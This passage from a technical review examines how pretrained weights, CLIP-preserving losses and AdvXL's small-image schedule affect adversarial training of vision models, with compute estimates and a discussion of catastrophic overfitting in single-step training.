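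Liu and colleagues used a different baseline, comparing a Swin-B trained from random weights with one that started from ImageNet-21k weights. The pretrained model therefore had two advantages, pre-training itself and a larger dataset. Even so, the final robust accuracies were 57.3% and 57.4%. Under PGD-100, the pretrained model was one point behind. Its clean accuracy was 0.9 points higher, a difference of only nine of the 1,000 test images.

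The clearest benefit was faster training. Liu and colleagues found that the pretrained Swin-B was about as robust after 100 epochs as the one trained from random weights for 300 epochs. With their three-step attack, training for 200 fewer epochs saves 800 forward-backward passes per image. ImageNet-21k has about 11 times as many images as ImageNet-1k, so this saving equals roughly 73 epochs of ordinary training on the larger set. Pretraining the weights instead of downloading them might therefore use up the entire saving.

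The two studies have consistent results, although their baselines differ. Liu and colleagues show that a long training run from random weights can match a pretrained start. Singh and colleagues show that the extra images used to train an ImageNet-21k classifier give no measurable gain over starting from an ImageNet-1k classifier, as Mo and colleagues had found on CIFAR-10.

A likely reason is that clean pre-training teaches a network which features identify an object in an unmodified photograph, but not which of those features an attacker can't change within 4/255. The network learns that only from adversarial examples, which in both studies came from the same 1.28 million images. The learning curves fit this explanation. When Liu and colleagues began adversarial training from 21k weights, clean accuracy fell, then only partly recovered. They describe this as catastrophic forgetting, in which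 the new training overwrites part of what the network had learned.

The Swin-B result doesn't settle whether pretrained weights give a better model after a long run, because Liu and colleagues list 300 epochs for runs without pretrained weights but give no length for runs with them. If the pretrained run stopped at around 100 epochs, it reached the same robustness with a third of the adversarial training, and might have become more robust with another 200 epochs.

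### Masked-image pre-training

SimMIM needs no labels, because it trains the network to predict the hidden pixels in each image from the visible ones. Liu and colleagues chose it over MAE, a similar method, because SimMIM weights exist for Swin, the more robust architecture in their tests.

Starting from SimMIM weights gave 55.9% robust accuracy, 1.4 points less than starting from random weights. This is weak evidence of harm, because each model came from a single run and the standard error of the difference on 1,000 images is about one point if the two models disagree on one image in ten. Unlike the 21k weights, SimMIM weights did not speed up training. The robust accuracy curve stayed close to the curve from random weights, and Liu and colleagues conclude that SimMIM's features do not help adversarial training.

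That conclusion may be too broad. A SimMIM network has learned about shapes and textures but has never assigned an image to a class, so it lacks the low initial clean loss that seems to make a warm start work. Masked-image weights can work very well after ordinary training on labels. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a ViT-B that started from MAE weights reached 83.6% clean accuracy, compared with 75.8% for one trained on labels alone. But Liu and colleagues started adversarial training directly from the SimMIM weights. The comparison with an ImageNet classifier would have been fairer if they had first trained the SimMIM network normally on ImageNet-1k.

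### Why the CLIP start lost seven points

The CLIP result is too large to be due to chance. The ViT-B that started from CLIP's image encoder was 6.9 points less robust than the one that started from random weights, and its clean accuracy was 5.7 points lower.

Liu and colleagues attribute the loss in performance to CLIP's training on text. They removed the text encoder before adversarial training, and they infer from the loss and accuracy curves that the image encoder then had to be "reconstructed", which left it poorly fitted to adversarial examples. Adversarial training may well have overwritten the CLIP features, but other causes could produce the same curves.

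One possible explanation for part of the gap is that the CLIP run was shorter than the baseline's 300 epochs. Singh and colleagues' ViT-S gained 4.8 points when they extended its adversarial training from 50 to 300 epochs, so the effect could be large.

The learning rate is another possible explanation. Liu and colleagues list a single peak rate, 0.0005, for all their transformers, with no lower rate for pretrained weights. Large early steps can destroy useful features before the network can adapt them. Singh and colleagues started from ImageNet-1k classifiers and used a peak rate of 0.001 without such damage, so 0.0005 isn't too high for every pretrained network. It may still be too high for CLIP weights, which a run at a lower rate would have tested.

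The third possible explanation is the new classifier head, the final layer that turns the encoder's vector into 1,000 class scores. CLIP has no such layer, so the adversarial run starts with an untrained one, whose first gradients are close to meaningless but still change the whole encoder. However, SimMIM weights also come without a classifier head, and the run that started from them lost at most 1.4 points. An untrained head is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, unless a plain ViT is much more sensitive to it than a Swin.

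The best evidence against Liu and colleagues' explanation comes from Ngnawé and colleagues' experiments on small datasets. Gradually raising the radius took their CLIP ViT-B from 5.7% to 39.1% average robust accuracy. The network had a random head and no text encoder in both cases, so the missing text encoder cannot explain the difference. ImageNet may behave differently, since those tasks had new classes and only a few thousand images. Still, the 42.8% probably reflects one training recipe rather than a limit of CLIP weights.

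### Losses that keep CLIP's structure

Another approach is to keep CLIP's matching of images and text while making the image encoder robust. Mao, Geng and colleagues (2023) proposed TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training, in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. They use CLIP's own text encoder in place of a new classifier head. For each class $c$, the text encoder turns a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" into a vector $t_c$, which stays fixed. The image encoder $\phi$ then learns from

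$$\min_{\phi}\sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ -\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(\phi(x_i+\delta),\,t_{y_i})/\tau\big)}{\sum_c\exp\big(\cos(\phi(x_i+\delta),\,t_c)/\tau\big)}$$

The cosine measures how closely the image's vector aligns with a text vector, and $\tau$ is a small constant that magnifies the differences between the cosines. The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the correct class $y_i$. This is the usual min-max objective with cross-entropy, except that the text vectors act as the classifier's final layer. CLIP can already classify many clean images this way, so training starts with a low clean loss and a meaningful final layer.

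Mao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on ImageNet and 15 other datasets. Its average robust accuracy was more than 31 points higher than the original CLIP's. They used small perturbations, mainly of 1/255. However, the loss uses only the names of ImageNet classes, so it does nothing to keep images of other things close to their own descriptions.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) address this in *Robust CLIP* with a loss called FARE, which uses neither labels nor text. They keep a frozen copy $\phi_0$ of the original image encoder and train a second copy $\phi$ to give the same vector when the image is under attack:

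$$\min_{\phi}\sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \big\|\phi(x_i+\delta)-\phi_0(x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

The attack searches for the perturbation that moves the vector furthest from its original position, and training moves it back toward that position. Because a perturbation of zero is allowed, the same loss also limits how far the vectors of clean images can move.

Keeping the vectors in place protects every use of them at once. For any text vector $t$, a short calculation with the triangle inequality gives

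$$\big|\cos(\phi(x+\delta),t)-\cos(\phi_0(x),t)\big|\ \le\ \frac{2\,\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\|_2}{\|\phi_0(x)\|_2}$$

If the original vector has length 10 and an attack can move it by at most 0.1, its cosine similarity with any text vector changes by at most 0.02. This bound holds only for images on which the loss is small, and training makes the loss small on ImageNet images. How well the bound carries over to other images has to be measured.

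In Schlarmann and colleagues' comparison of the two losses, TeCoA was more robust on ImageNet, whose labels it had used, while FARE kept more of CLIP's clean accuracy on other datasets. FARE also takes little training. Its two epochs on ImageNet with a ten-step attack need about 22 forward-backward passes per image, compared with 150 for a 50-epoch run with a two-step attack.

CLIP weights are therefore a workable start for adversarial training, at least for small perturbations. We can't tell from TeCoA and FARE whether Liu and colleagues' run needed the text encoder, because both methods also avoid a random head and train only briefly. FARE also works without any text during training. It instead preserves the positions of CLIP's image vectors.

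Published robust accuracies are not a fair basis for ranking these models against ImageNet classifiers. Zero-shot accuracy is measured on classes for which the model has had no labelled training images, and it depends on how well the text describes each class, whereas an ImageNet classifier is trained on about 1,300 labelled photographs of each class. TeCoA's ImageNet score isn't zero-shot, because the method trains on ImageNet's labels. The published tests also tend to use radii of 1/255 or 2/255, while ImageNet comparisons ordinarily use 4/255. Schlarmann and colleagues also use a larger encoder, ViT-L, and only part of AutoAttack. A fair comparison would need the same encoder size, images, radius and attack, with a new classifier head in one run and text vectors in the other.

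### Forty sets of weights on small datasets

Many users of pretrained weights have a small dataset of their own rather than ImageNet. Heuillet and colleagues (2025) compared 40 sets of starting weights for this case in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*. Their six datasets cover aircraft, cars, flowers, pets, everyday objects and satellite images, with between about 1,000 and 7,000 training images each. They trained against a ten-step l-infinity attack at 4/255, with one of two losses. The first is the usual cross-entropy on adversarial examples. The second is TRADES, which has a separate term for the clean image $x$:

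$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TRADES}}=\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)$$

The first term trains the model to predict the correct label for the clean image. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the adversarial example $x'$ replaces the clean image. The constant $\beta$, which Heuillet and colleagues fixed at 1, sets the balance between the two.

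Heuillet and colleagues tested each model on clean images, on images with common corruptions such as noise and blur, and under AutoAttack with l-infinity, l2 and l1 limits. The table gives average accuracy over the five tests and six datasets after 50 epochs of training all the weights. These averages are calculated from the summed scores they report.

| Starting weights | ConvNeXt-B, usual loss | ConvNeXt-B, TRADES | ViT-B, usual loss | ViT-B, TRADES |
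|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 48.0% | 54.7% | 37.7% | 41.7% |
| ImageNet-21k | 53.3% | 66.0% | 29.1% | 30.7% |
| ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 50.4% | 56.7% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| CLIP | 51.4% | 64.7% | 28.5% | 42.8% |
| CLIP, then ImageNet | 32.5% | 48.8% | 19.4% | 50.8% |
| MAE | – | – | 35.5% | 36.4% |
| DINO | – | – | 22.1% | 17.8% |
| Robust ImageNet-1k | 45.9% | 55.4% | 25.8% | 30.9% |

More pre-training data helped ConvNeXt-B. With TRADES, ImageNet-21k weights beat ImageNet-1k weights by 11.3 points and gave the best result of all 80 combinations of weights and loss. CLIP weights, trained on two billion image-caption pairs from the web, were close behind. On ImageNet, a larger pre-training set had added nothing. The size of the target dataset probably explains the difference. A few thousand photographs of aircraft are too few to teach a network good features, so whatever it learned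 about aircraft beforehand still matters after adversarial training.

For ViT-B, the order was nearly reversed. ImageNet-21k weights did worse than ImageNet-1k weights by 8.6 points with the usual loss and by 11.0 with TRADES. The architecture doesn't obviously explain why the larger dataset helped ConvNeXt-B and hurt ViT-B, so the ConvNeXt-B result doesn't show that 21k weights are a better start in general.

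The loss mattered as much as the weights. Switching from the usual loss to TRADES raised CLIP ViT-B by 14.3 points, moving it from behind the ImageNet-1k weights to slightly ahead of them. CLIP weights that had also had ordinary training on ImageNet gained even more, rising from the lowest ViT-B score with the usual loss (19.4%) to the highest with TRADES (50.8%).

This last case counts against the idea that CLIP weights fail because they have lost their text encoder. The network was already an ordinary classifier, without the text encoder, before any attack began, and it still failed with the usual loss. TRADES may help because its first term always trains the network on clean images, even while the adversarial examples are too hard. Gradually increasing the radius does something similar in the first epochs.

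Some of the differences in the table may come from tuning. Heuillet and colleagues searched for learning rates and weight penalties separately for each case, but limited every search to 140 minutes. That allows fewer trials for large networks, so good weights could score poorly because of an unlucky search. The averages also mix clean accuracy with robustness, so a model can rank high without being the most resistant to l-infinity attacks.

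The original DINO, a 2021 method that trains an image encoder without labels, did very badly in the comparison. The comparison did not include Meta's much stronger DINOv3 or SigLIP 2, Google's newer counterpart to CLIP, both from 2025. The original DINO's low score is a poor guide to how either would do, because the CLIP results show how much the outcome depends on the loss and the network.

### Robust weights as a start

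The last row of the table covers models that had already been adversarially trained on ImageNet-1k. The fairest comparison is with ordinary weights trained on the same images. For ConvNeXt-B with TRADES, the two were almost equal, at 55.4% and 54.7%. For DeiT-S, a network about a quarter the size, robust weights gave 44.0% and ordinary ones 22.9%. ViT-B did better from ordinary weights.

Robust weights had a more consistent advantage when training was restricted. Heuillet and colleagues repeated the comparison with only five epochs, and then with 50 epochs in which they froze the encoder and trained only the classifier head. Robust weights took the first three places in both cases. Training can't make a frozen encoder robust, so any robustness must come from the pretrained weights. Both methods used less compute than full training but gave much weaker models. The top-ranked model with a frozen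 encoder averaged about 30%, less than half of the 66.0% from full training.

Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) reached the stronger conclusion in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* that methods that train only a small part of the network need to start from robust weights. They started ViT-B and Swin-B from ordinary or robust ImageNet-1k weights and adversarially trained them on CIFAR-10 and Caltech256 at a radius of 8/255. They compared full training with five partial-training methods. Some add small trainable modules to a frozen network, and others train only its bias terms or classifier head.

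Robust weights gave higher robust accuracy in every case. With ordinary weights, all the parameter-efficient methods stayed below 20% on Caltech256, and training only the head gave less than 5% on both datasets. Hua and colleagues also tried CLIP weights, which gave no higher robust accuracy after fine-tuning than ordinary ImageNet-1k weights and much lower than robust weights. They recommend a smaller robust model over a larger ordinary one.

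Heuillet and colleagues got their best results from ordinary weights, but they trained and tested their models differently from Hua and colleagues. Hua and colleagues measured only l-infinity robustness, at twice the radius, and trained with the usual loss. Clean accuracy does not count towards that measure, and the larger radius makes it harder to start from weights with no robustness. Heuillet and colleagues used TRADES and a score in which two of the five tests involve no attack. Both choices favour good clean features. Robust weights are the safer choice when the attack is strong or the training budget is small. With a small radius, full training and a loss that includes clean images, a good ordinary ConvNeXt can match or beat them.

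### Training the classifier head first

Even robust weights need a new classifier head for a new task, and Hua and colleagues found that initializing the head randomly can lose much of the weights' robustness. Their remedy, robust linear initialization (RoLI), first freezes the robust encoder and adversarially trains only the head, then adversarially trains the whole network starting from that head. Because the trained head gives useful gradients, the second stage is less likely to destroy features that already work.

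Across five datasets and four ways of training the second stage, RoLI raised clean accuracy by 3.9 points and robust accuracy by 2.4 on average. The gain was largest when the second stage trained every weight:

| Dataset | Random head, PGD-10 | RoLI, PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 59.1% | 60.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.6% | 37.4% |
| Caltech256 | 49.1% | 55.4% |
| Birds | 31.6% | 32.0% |
| Dogs | 24.8% | 45.6% |

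These figures are for Swin-B at 8/255. The average gain is 6.2 points, but it falls to 2.6 without the dogs dataset. That dataset's photographs and breeds come from ImageNet, so the encoder had already learned the task, and RoLI mainly prevented full training from doing damage. Training only the head gave 45.5% on dogs, and the second stage changed this by only 0.1 points. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the result was 73.5% both before and after the second stage.

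The other datasets also suggest that the head matters most when the encoder's features already suit the task. Hua and colleagues trained 51 models with different settings and compared training only the head with training the whole network. Where head-only training did relatively well in ordinary training, it also tended to do relatively well in adversarial training, with a correlation of 0.896. A practitioner can therefore make the comparison with ordinary training first, which takes less compute, to judge whether a robust encoder suits a new dataset.

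A head can help without being robust. On Caltech256, training a head in the ordinary way and then adversarially training the whole network gave 52.9%, achieving more than half of RoLI's gain over a random head. On CIFAR-10, the same method gave 59.3%, hardly better than with a random head. It would be easy to try this with CLIP's encoder on ImageNet by training a head on clean images before starting adversarial training. Liu and colleagues report no such run, so it is unknown how much of CLIP's seven-point loss came from its random head.

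## Cheap adversarial pre-training followed by short, strong fine-tuning

Robust weights are a good start for adversarial fine-tuning, but producing them by adversarial training on a billion web images would take too much compute at the usual amount per image. To reduce the compute per image, AdvXL trains adversarially for a long time on small images with a weak attack, then briefly on full-size images with a stronger one.

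### Earlier methods behind AdvXL

In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika adversarially pre-trained a network on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, then continued adversarial training on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They reported robust accuracy about ten points higher than the previous best. Their method added training data but did not reduce the compute needed for the attack.

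Other researchers worked on reducing the computation the attack requires. "Free" adversarial training, from 2019, uses a single backward pass to compute the gradients for both the perturbation and the weights. It repeats this several times on the same batch, updating both each time, and runs fewer epochs to compensate. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) went back to the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and started it from a random perturbation instead of the clean image. One epoch then takes as much computation as two epochs of ordinary training.

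Wong and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, using the same training speedups for each. They measured robust accuracy with 50 steps of PGD and ten random restarts.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| "Free", 8 repeats per batch | 78.4% | 46.2% | 21 minutes |
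| PGD-7 | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

In this comparison, single-step training took less than a fifth of the time of PGD training but scored 4.6 points lower, although "Fast is better than free" describes it as equally effective. On ImageNet, the paper's single-step method reached 43% robust accuracy at a radius of 2/255 (half the usual radius) in 12 hours, compared with 50 hours for "free" training.

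*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes an earlier proposal to start training with FGSM and switch to PGD later, because the inner maximization has to be solved more accurately towards the end. AdvXL also uses a weaker attack first and a stronger one later.

The idea of training on small images came from CLIPA, a method for training CLIP with less compute and without adversarial attacks. Li, Wang and Xie, who later worked on AdvXL, reported in *An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training* (2023) that larger encoders lose less accuracy when trained on fewer tokens. A large model can therefore be trained mostly on very small images, then briefly on full-size ones. Small images save more total compute in adversarial training because they also reduce the compute for each attack step, which requires a pass through the network.

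### The procedure

AdvXL's default first stage uses 112 by 112 pixel images and PGD-1 with a step size of 4/255, equal to the full perturbation radius. On ImageNet-1k, this stage lasts 200 epochs, or 256 million samples. The second stage uses 224 by 224 pixel images and PGD-3 with the same step size, for 20 epochs in the ablations and 30 in the main runs.

For the two largest models, ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14, Wang and colleagues list this schedule in their code repository:

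1. 5.12 billion samples from DataComp-1B at 84 by 84 pixels, with two attack steps;
2. 38.4 million samples at 224 by 224 pixels, with three attack steps;
3. 6.4 million samples at 336 by 336 pixels, again with three steps.

The first stage goes through DataComp-1B roughly four times, with a frozen CLIP text encoder supplying the targets. The later stages use ImageNet-1k, where 38.4 million samples equal 30 epochs and 6.4 million equal five.

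AdvXL's image encoder starts from random weights. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues train it with RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix. This heavy augmentation had made adversarial training of a DeiT-S fail for Bai and colleagues, but it worked for AdvXL's ViT-B. The reason may be that a single attack step on a small image makes early training easier, or that AdvXL warms up the learning rate.

Small images rule out some architectures. Swin's last group of layers processes the image as a grid one thirty-second of its original width. For a 112-pixel image, that grid is 3 by 3, smaller than the 7 by 7 window in which Swin computes attention. Wang and colleagues therefore could not train a Swin this way without changing its design, although a Swin-L held the previous record for robust accuracy. A plain ViT avoids this problem because the same layers can process 49 tokens or 196.

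### Masking or shrinking the images

There are several ways to give a ViT fewer tokens. Random masking divides the image into patches and drops some of them at random. Block masking keeps one connected block of patches, on the assumption that objects tend to be near the centre. Resizing shrinks the whole image, so each patch covers more of the scene in less detail.

Wang and colleagues compared the three with a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-1k. They trained every model in the table for 200 epochs with PGD-1, followed by 20 epochs of full-size fine-tuning with PGD-3. The compute column covers only the first 200 epochs.

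| First-stage images | Tokens | Compute | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels, nothing removed | 196 | 1.0 | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| 160 pixels | 100 | 0.5 | 74.7% | 53.9% |
| 224 pixels, half masked at random | 98 | 0.5 | 72.0% | 51.9% |
| 224 pixels, block of half kept | 98 | 0.5 | 72.3% | 52.0% |
| 112 pixels | 49 | 0.25 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| 224 pixels, three quarters masked at random | 49 | 0.25 | 67.3% | 46.5% |
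| 224 pixels, block of a quarter kept | 49 | 0.25 | 70.6% | 49.3% |
| 96 pixels | 36 | 0.18 | 70.0% | 49.9% |

Resizing worked best. With 49 tokens, it gave 6.0 points more robust accuracy than random masking and 3.2 more than block masking, and it did slightly better than either kind of masking did with twice as many tokens. Wang and colleagues think resizing loses the least information. Keeping only a quarter of the patches in a photograph of a dog may leave out its head, whereas shrinking the photograph keeps the whole dog in view.

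Shrinking the images to 112 pixels lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and robust accuracy by 2.0. At 96 pixels the losses rose to 5.5 and 4.6 points. A ViT-B/16 has 36 tokens at 96 pixels, as many as a ViT-H/14 or ViT-g/14 at 84 pixels. Using so few tokens for the largest models therefore relies on CLIPA's finding that larger models tolerate a reduction in tokens better. That finding comes from training without attacks, and Wang and colleagues did not repeat the ablation with adversarial training of a large model.

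### How strong the attack has to be in each stage

The next table shows the attack ablation, which used 112-pixel images in the first stage. The step size was 3/255 when the first stage used two or three attack steps and 4/255 otherwise.

| First-stage steps | Fine-tuning steps | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no fine-tuning | 68.5% | 39.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 75.0% | 50.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 73.2% | 52.3% |
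| 1 | 3 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 3 | 72.1% | 52.6% |
| 3 | 3 | 71.8% | 52.5% |

Strengthening the pre-training attack from one step to three doubled the compute for that stage, but left robust accuracy at 52.5% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points. During fine-tuning, the same change raised robust accuracy by 1.9 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.0 points. Nearly all of the gain in robust accuracy came from the second step. Wang and colleagues report a single figure for each setting, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points mean little.

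Fine-tuning raised robust accuracy by 13.2 points, from 39.3% to 52.5%. Of this gain, 11.3 points came from training on full-size images and for 20 more epochs, since fine-tuning with a single attack step already gave 50.6%. The stronger attack added only 1.9 points, although Wang and colleagues describe the procedure as going from weak to strong attacks.

One likely reason is that a full-size image gives an attacker finer patterns to work with. Each colour value in a 112-pixel image corresponds to a block of 2 by 2 values in a 224-pixel one, so the first stage never trains against patterns that vary within such a block. The result for 160-pixel images only partly fits this explanation. Those images were much closer to full size, yet fine-tuning still raised robust accuracy by 10.7 points, from 43.2% to 53.9%, while clean accuracy hardly changed (74.4% to 74.7%). Wang and colleagues do not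 state what image size they used to test the models without fine-tuning, and a mismatch between training and test sizes could explain part of the gap.

They also spent the compute for fine-tuning on a longer first stage instead, and describe the results as significantly inferior, without giving figures.

One useful comparison missing from the ablation is conventional adversarial training, with full-size images and PGD-3 from the beginning. Even the 224-pixel model in the first table used PGD-1 in its first stage. The closest substitute is Rebuffi and colleagues' 300-epoch ViT-B, which was trained on full-size images with two attack steps and has 53.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. AdvXL's ViT-B, with 30 epochs of fine-tuning, has 53.0% under PGD-20, so its accuracy under AutoAttack is probably lower. But it used a quarter as much compute as Rebuffi's model.

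The other missing run is a first stage with no attack. It would take half as much compute as PGD-1, and Singh and colleagues' warm-started models show that adversarial training can work from ordinary weights. Without this run, we cannot tell how much of AdvXL's success comes from attacking the images during pre-training rather than just pre-training on them.

### The compute for a run on ImageNet

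The cost of training on one image is roughly proportional to the number of tokens times the number of forward-backward passes. A first-stage image in the default recipe has 49 tokens and needs two passes, while a fine-tuning image has 196 tokens and needs four. The ratio is

$$\frac{49}{196}\times\frac{2}{4}=\frac{1}{8}$$

so eight first-stage images cost as much as one fine-tuning image. (Attention itself grows with the square of the number of tokens, but it is a small part of the total at these sizes.)

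The compute saving over a whole run is smaller than in pre-training alone, because fine-tuning takes more than half of the compute AdvXL uses to train a ViT-B on ImageNet. The 200 epochs of pre-training use as much compute as 25 epochs of fine-tuning. Adding the 30 epochs of fine-tuning brings the total to the equivalent of 55, about a quarter of the 230 needed if every epoch used as much compute as a fine-tuning epoch.

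By the same count, with 20 epochs of fine-tuning, the second stage in the ablations uses 80% as much compute as the first, while Wang and colleagues put it at around 60%. They also say that 112-pixel images cut total computation by 75%, but this applies only to the first stage. Across both stages, the 112-pixel run uses 62.5% less compute than the 224-pixel run.

### The compute for 5.12 billion web images

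For the largest models, the first stage is so long that the other two add little to the total compute. A ViT-H/14 or ViT-g/14 splits an image into 36 tokens at 84 pixels, 256 at 224 and 576 at 336. The last two columns of this table give compute in forward-backward passes on a 224-pixel image.

| Image size | Samples | Tokens | Passes per image | Full-size passes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
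| 84 pixels | 5.12 billion | 36 | 3 | 2.16 billion | 91% |
| 224 pixels | 38.4 million | 256 | 4 | 0.15 billion | 6% |
| 336 pixels | 6.4 million | 576 | 4 | 0.06 billion | 2% |

The whole run takes as much compute as about 2.37 billion full-size passes. Each first-stage image takes 36/256 × 3/4, or about 1/9.5, of the full per-image compute. With one attack step instead of two, it would take about 1/14.

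Wang and colleagues say that training on the 5.12 billion samples at full resolution with strong attacks would take about 20 times as much compute as they used. At 224 pixels with PGD-3, those samples would need 20.5 billion passes, which is 8.6 times the compute they used. At 336 pixels, each pass takes 2.25 times as much compute, and the ratio becomes 19.4. The figure of 20 is therefore correct if "full resolution" means 336 pixels, the size used in the last stage. Elsewhere in the paper, however, the term means 224 pixels, and nearly all the earlier robust models they compare with were trained at that size. Eight or nine times is therefore the fairer figure for comparison with ordinary practice.

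They also say that the ViT-g took only about 15 times the compute of the previous best model, Liu and colleagues' Swin-L. Their table lists 63.4 units for the ViT-g and 4.0 for the Swin-L, a ratio of 15.9, where one unit is 10 billion GFLOPS and a GFLOP is a billion arithmetic operations. But the 4.0 seems too low. The table lists 1.8 units for a ConvNeXt-L trained on 128 million samples with three attack steps. Liu and colleagues' ConvNeXt-L used the same number of steps on three times as many samples, so it should have about 5.4 units, but it is also listed at 4.0. The Swin-L needs about as many operations per pass as the ConvNeXt-L, so its figure should also be about 5.4. The table seems to count three passes per image for these two models instead of four. If the Swin-L took 5.4 units, the ViT-g took about 12 times as much compute.

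Most of this factor comes from the size of the network. Each pass through the ViT-g takes nearly eight times as many operations as a pass through the Swin-L. AdvXL used 2.37 billion full-size passes, only about one and a half times the Swin-L's 1.5 billion (384 million samples times four passes). It could still train on 13 times as many samples as the Swin-L because most of its images were so small.

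The totals in the table count only the forward part of each pass. For example, the 2.0 units for Rebuffi and colleagues' ViT-B equal 384 million samples times three passes times 17.6 billion operations per forward pass. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation, so the true totals are roughly three times higher. This applies to every model, so the ratios between them don't change. The totals also leave out the earlier CLIPA run that produced the frozen text encoder.

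It is unclear how many attack steps one of the long runs used. In their scaling study, Wang and colleagues list a ViT-H with one first-stage step on 5.12 billion samples and a total of 26.6 units. In the final comparison and the repository, the ViT-H has two steps and a total of 39.6 units. The 13-unit difference matches one additional pass over the 5.12 billion images plus the stage at 336 pixels. Each total is therefore consistent with its listed number of steps, which suggests two separate runs, but Wang and colleagues do not confirm this.

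### Catastrophic overfitting

The number of attack steps matters because single-step training can fail suddenly partway through a run. The model's robustness to multi-step attacks drops to almost zero, while its accuracy against the single-step attack used in training rises. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded a typical case with a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, trained with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, and its accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

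FGSM computes the gradient of the loss only once, at the original image. This finds the worst perturbation only if the gradient stays the same throughout the allowed range, or in other words if the loss is locally linear. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this with what they call gradient alignment:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),y),\ \nabla_x\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\eta),y)\big)\Big]$$

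Here $\eta$ is random noise within the radius. The value is 1 if the loss is linear around the images and close to 0 if the gradient at a nearby point is unrelated to the gradient at the image. It drops sharply when catastrophic overfitting occurs.

Training itself can cause the drop. The weight updates lower the loss only on the perturbations that FGSM finds. The network can achieve this by becoming robust, or by making the loss surface so curved that the gradient at the image points towards a harmless perturbation. In the second case, PGD still finds harmful perturbations because it recomputes the gradient after each step. FGSM no longer finds them, so from then on the network is in effect training on clean images.

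Wong and colleagues found that a random start prevents the collapse if the step is not too large. With a step of 10/255, their CIFAR-10 model had 46.1% robust accuracy with a random start and 0.00% without one. With a step of 16/255, accuracy was 0.00% even with a random start. They thought the random start helped by making the perturbations more varied.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation and rejected it. They trained with PGD-10 but pushed every colour value to the edge of the allowed range, which removed the variety, and robust accuracy stayed at about 50.6%. Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter. If the noise is uniform over the whole allowed range and the step size is $\alpha$, the average l2 length of the perturbation is at most

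$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\epsilon^2}{3}}$$

where $d$ is the number of colour values. Without a random start the length is $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. For $\epsilon=8/255$ and $\alpha=10/255$, the formula gives about 7/255 times $\sqrt{d}$. A linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance, so FGSM makes smaller errors. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should then work just as well, and it did, with 45.4% robust accuracy compared with 45.6% for the random start. Both figures are from models whose training stopped before any collapse.

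Shortening the perturbation only raises the radius at which FGSM training fails. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM worked up to a radius of 6/255 and adding the random start raised this limit to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero.

### Whether it affects AdvXL's first stage

PGD-1 with a step of 4/255 is essentially the method of Wong and colleagues, but Wang and colleagues do not discuss catastrophic overfitting. Their ablations contain some evidence that it did not occur. The ViT-B had 39.3% accuracy under PGD-20 after the first stage, before it had trained on any multi-step attack, whereas a collapsed model would have been near zero. The ViT-B trained with single-step attacks in both stages is stronger evidence, since it reached 50.6% after 220 epochs in total.

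Debenedetti et al. and Singh et al. trained small convolutional networks on ImageNet with one attack step at 4/255, and these networks also kept their robustness, at around 45%.

The small radius is the most likely reason for this stability, as 4/255 is below both of the limits that Andriushchenko and Flammarion found on CIFAR-10. If AdvXL's attack starts from uniform noise over the full range, their formula gives an average perturbation length of at most 82% of $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, the same as plain FGSM with a step of about 3.3/255. The limits may differ on ImageNet, where the images have far more colour values and the networks are different. Halving the image width halves $\sqrt{d}$ and therefore the length of the perturbation, which could make the first stage safer than single-step training at full size. This depends on how curved the loss is at each image size, which Wang and colleagues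 did not measure.

There is much less evidence for the larger models. Wang and colleagues trained a ViT-L on 2.56 billion samples with a single attack step, but they report its robust accuracy only after fine-tuning. High accuracy at that point doesn't prove that the model stayed robust during the first stage. A network that collapsed would resemble one with clean pre-training, and 30 epochs of PGD-3 could make it robust again, just as adversarial training can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier robust. Fine-tuning can therefore repair the damage from catastrophic overfitting, but it also hides whether any occurred. Testing the web-trained models with PGD-20 before fine-tuning would show whether they had collapsed.

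The two released models used two attack steps in the first stage, which should lower the risk but increase that stage's compute by 50%. Wang and colleagues don't explain why they chose two. They also used two steps for a ViT-H on ImageNet-1k but one for a ViT-H on ImageNet-21k, so the choice did not depend on model size alone.

### Newer work on single-step training

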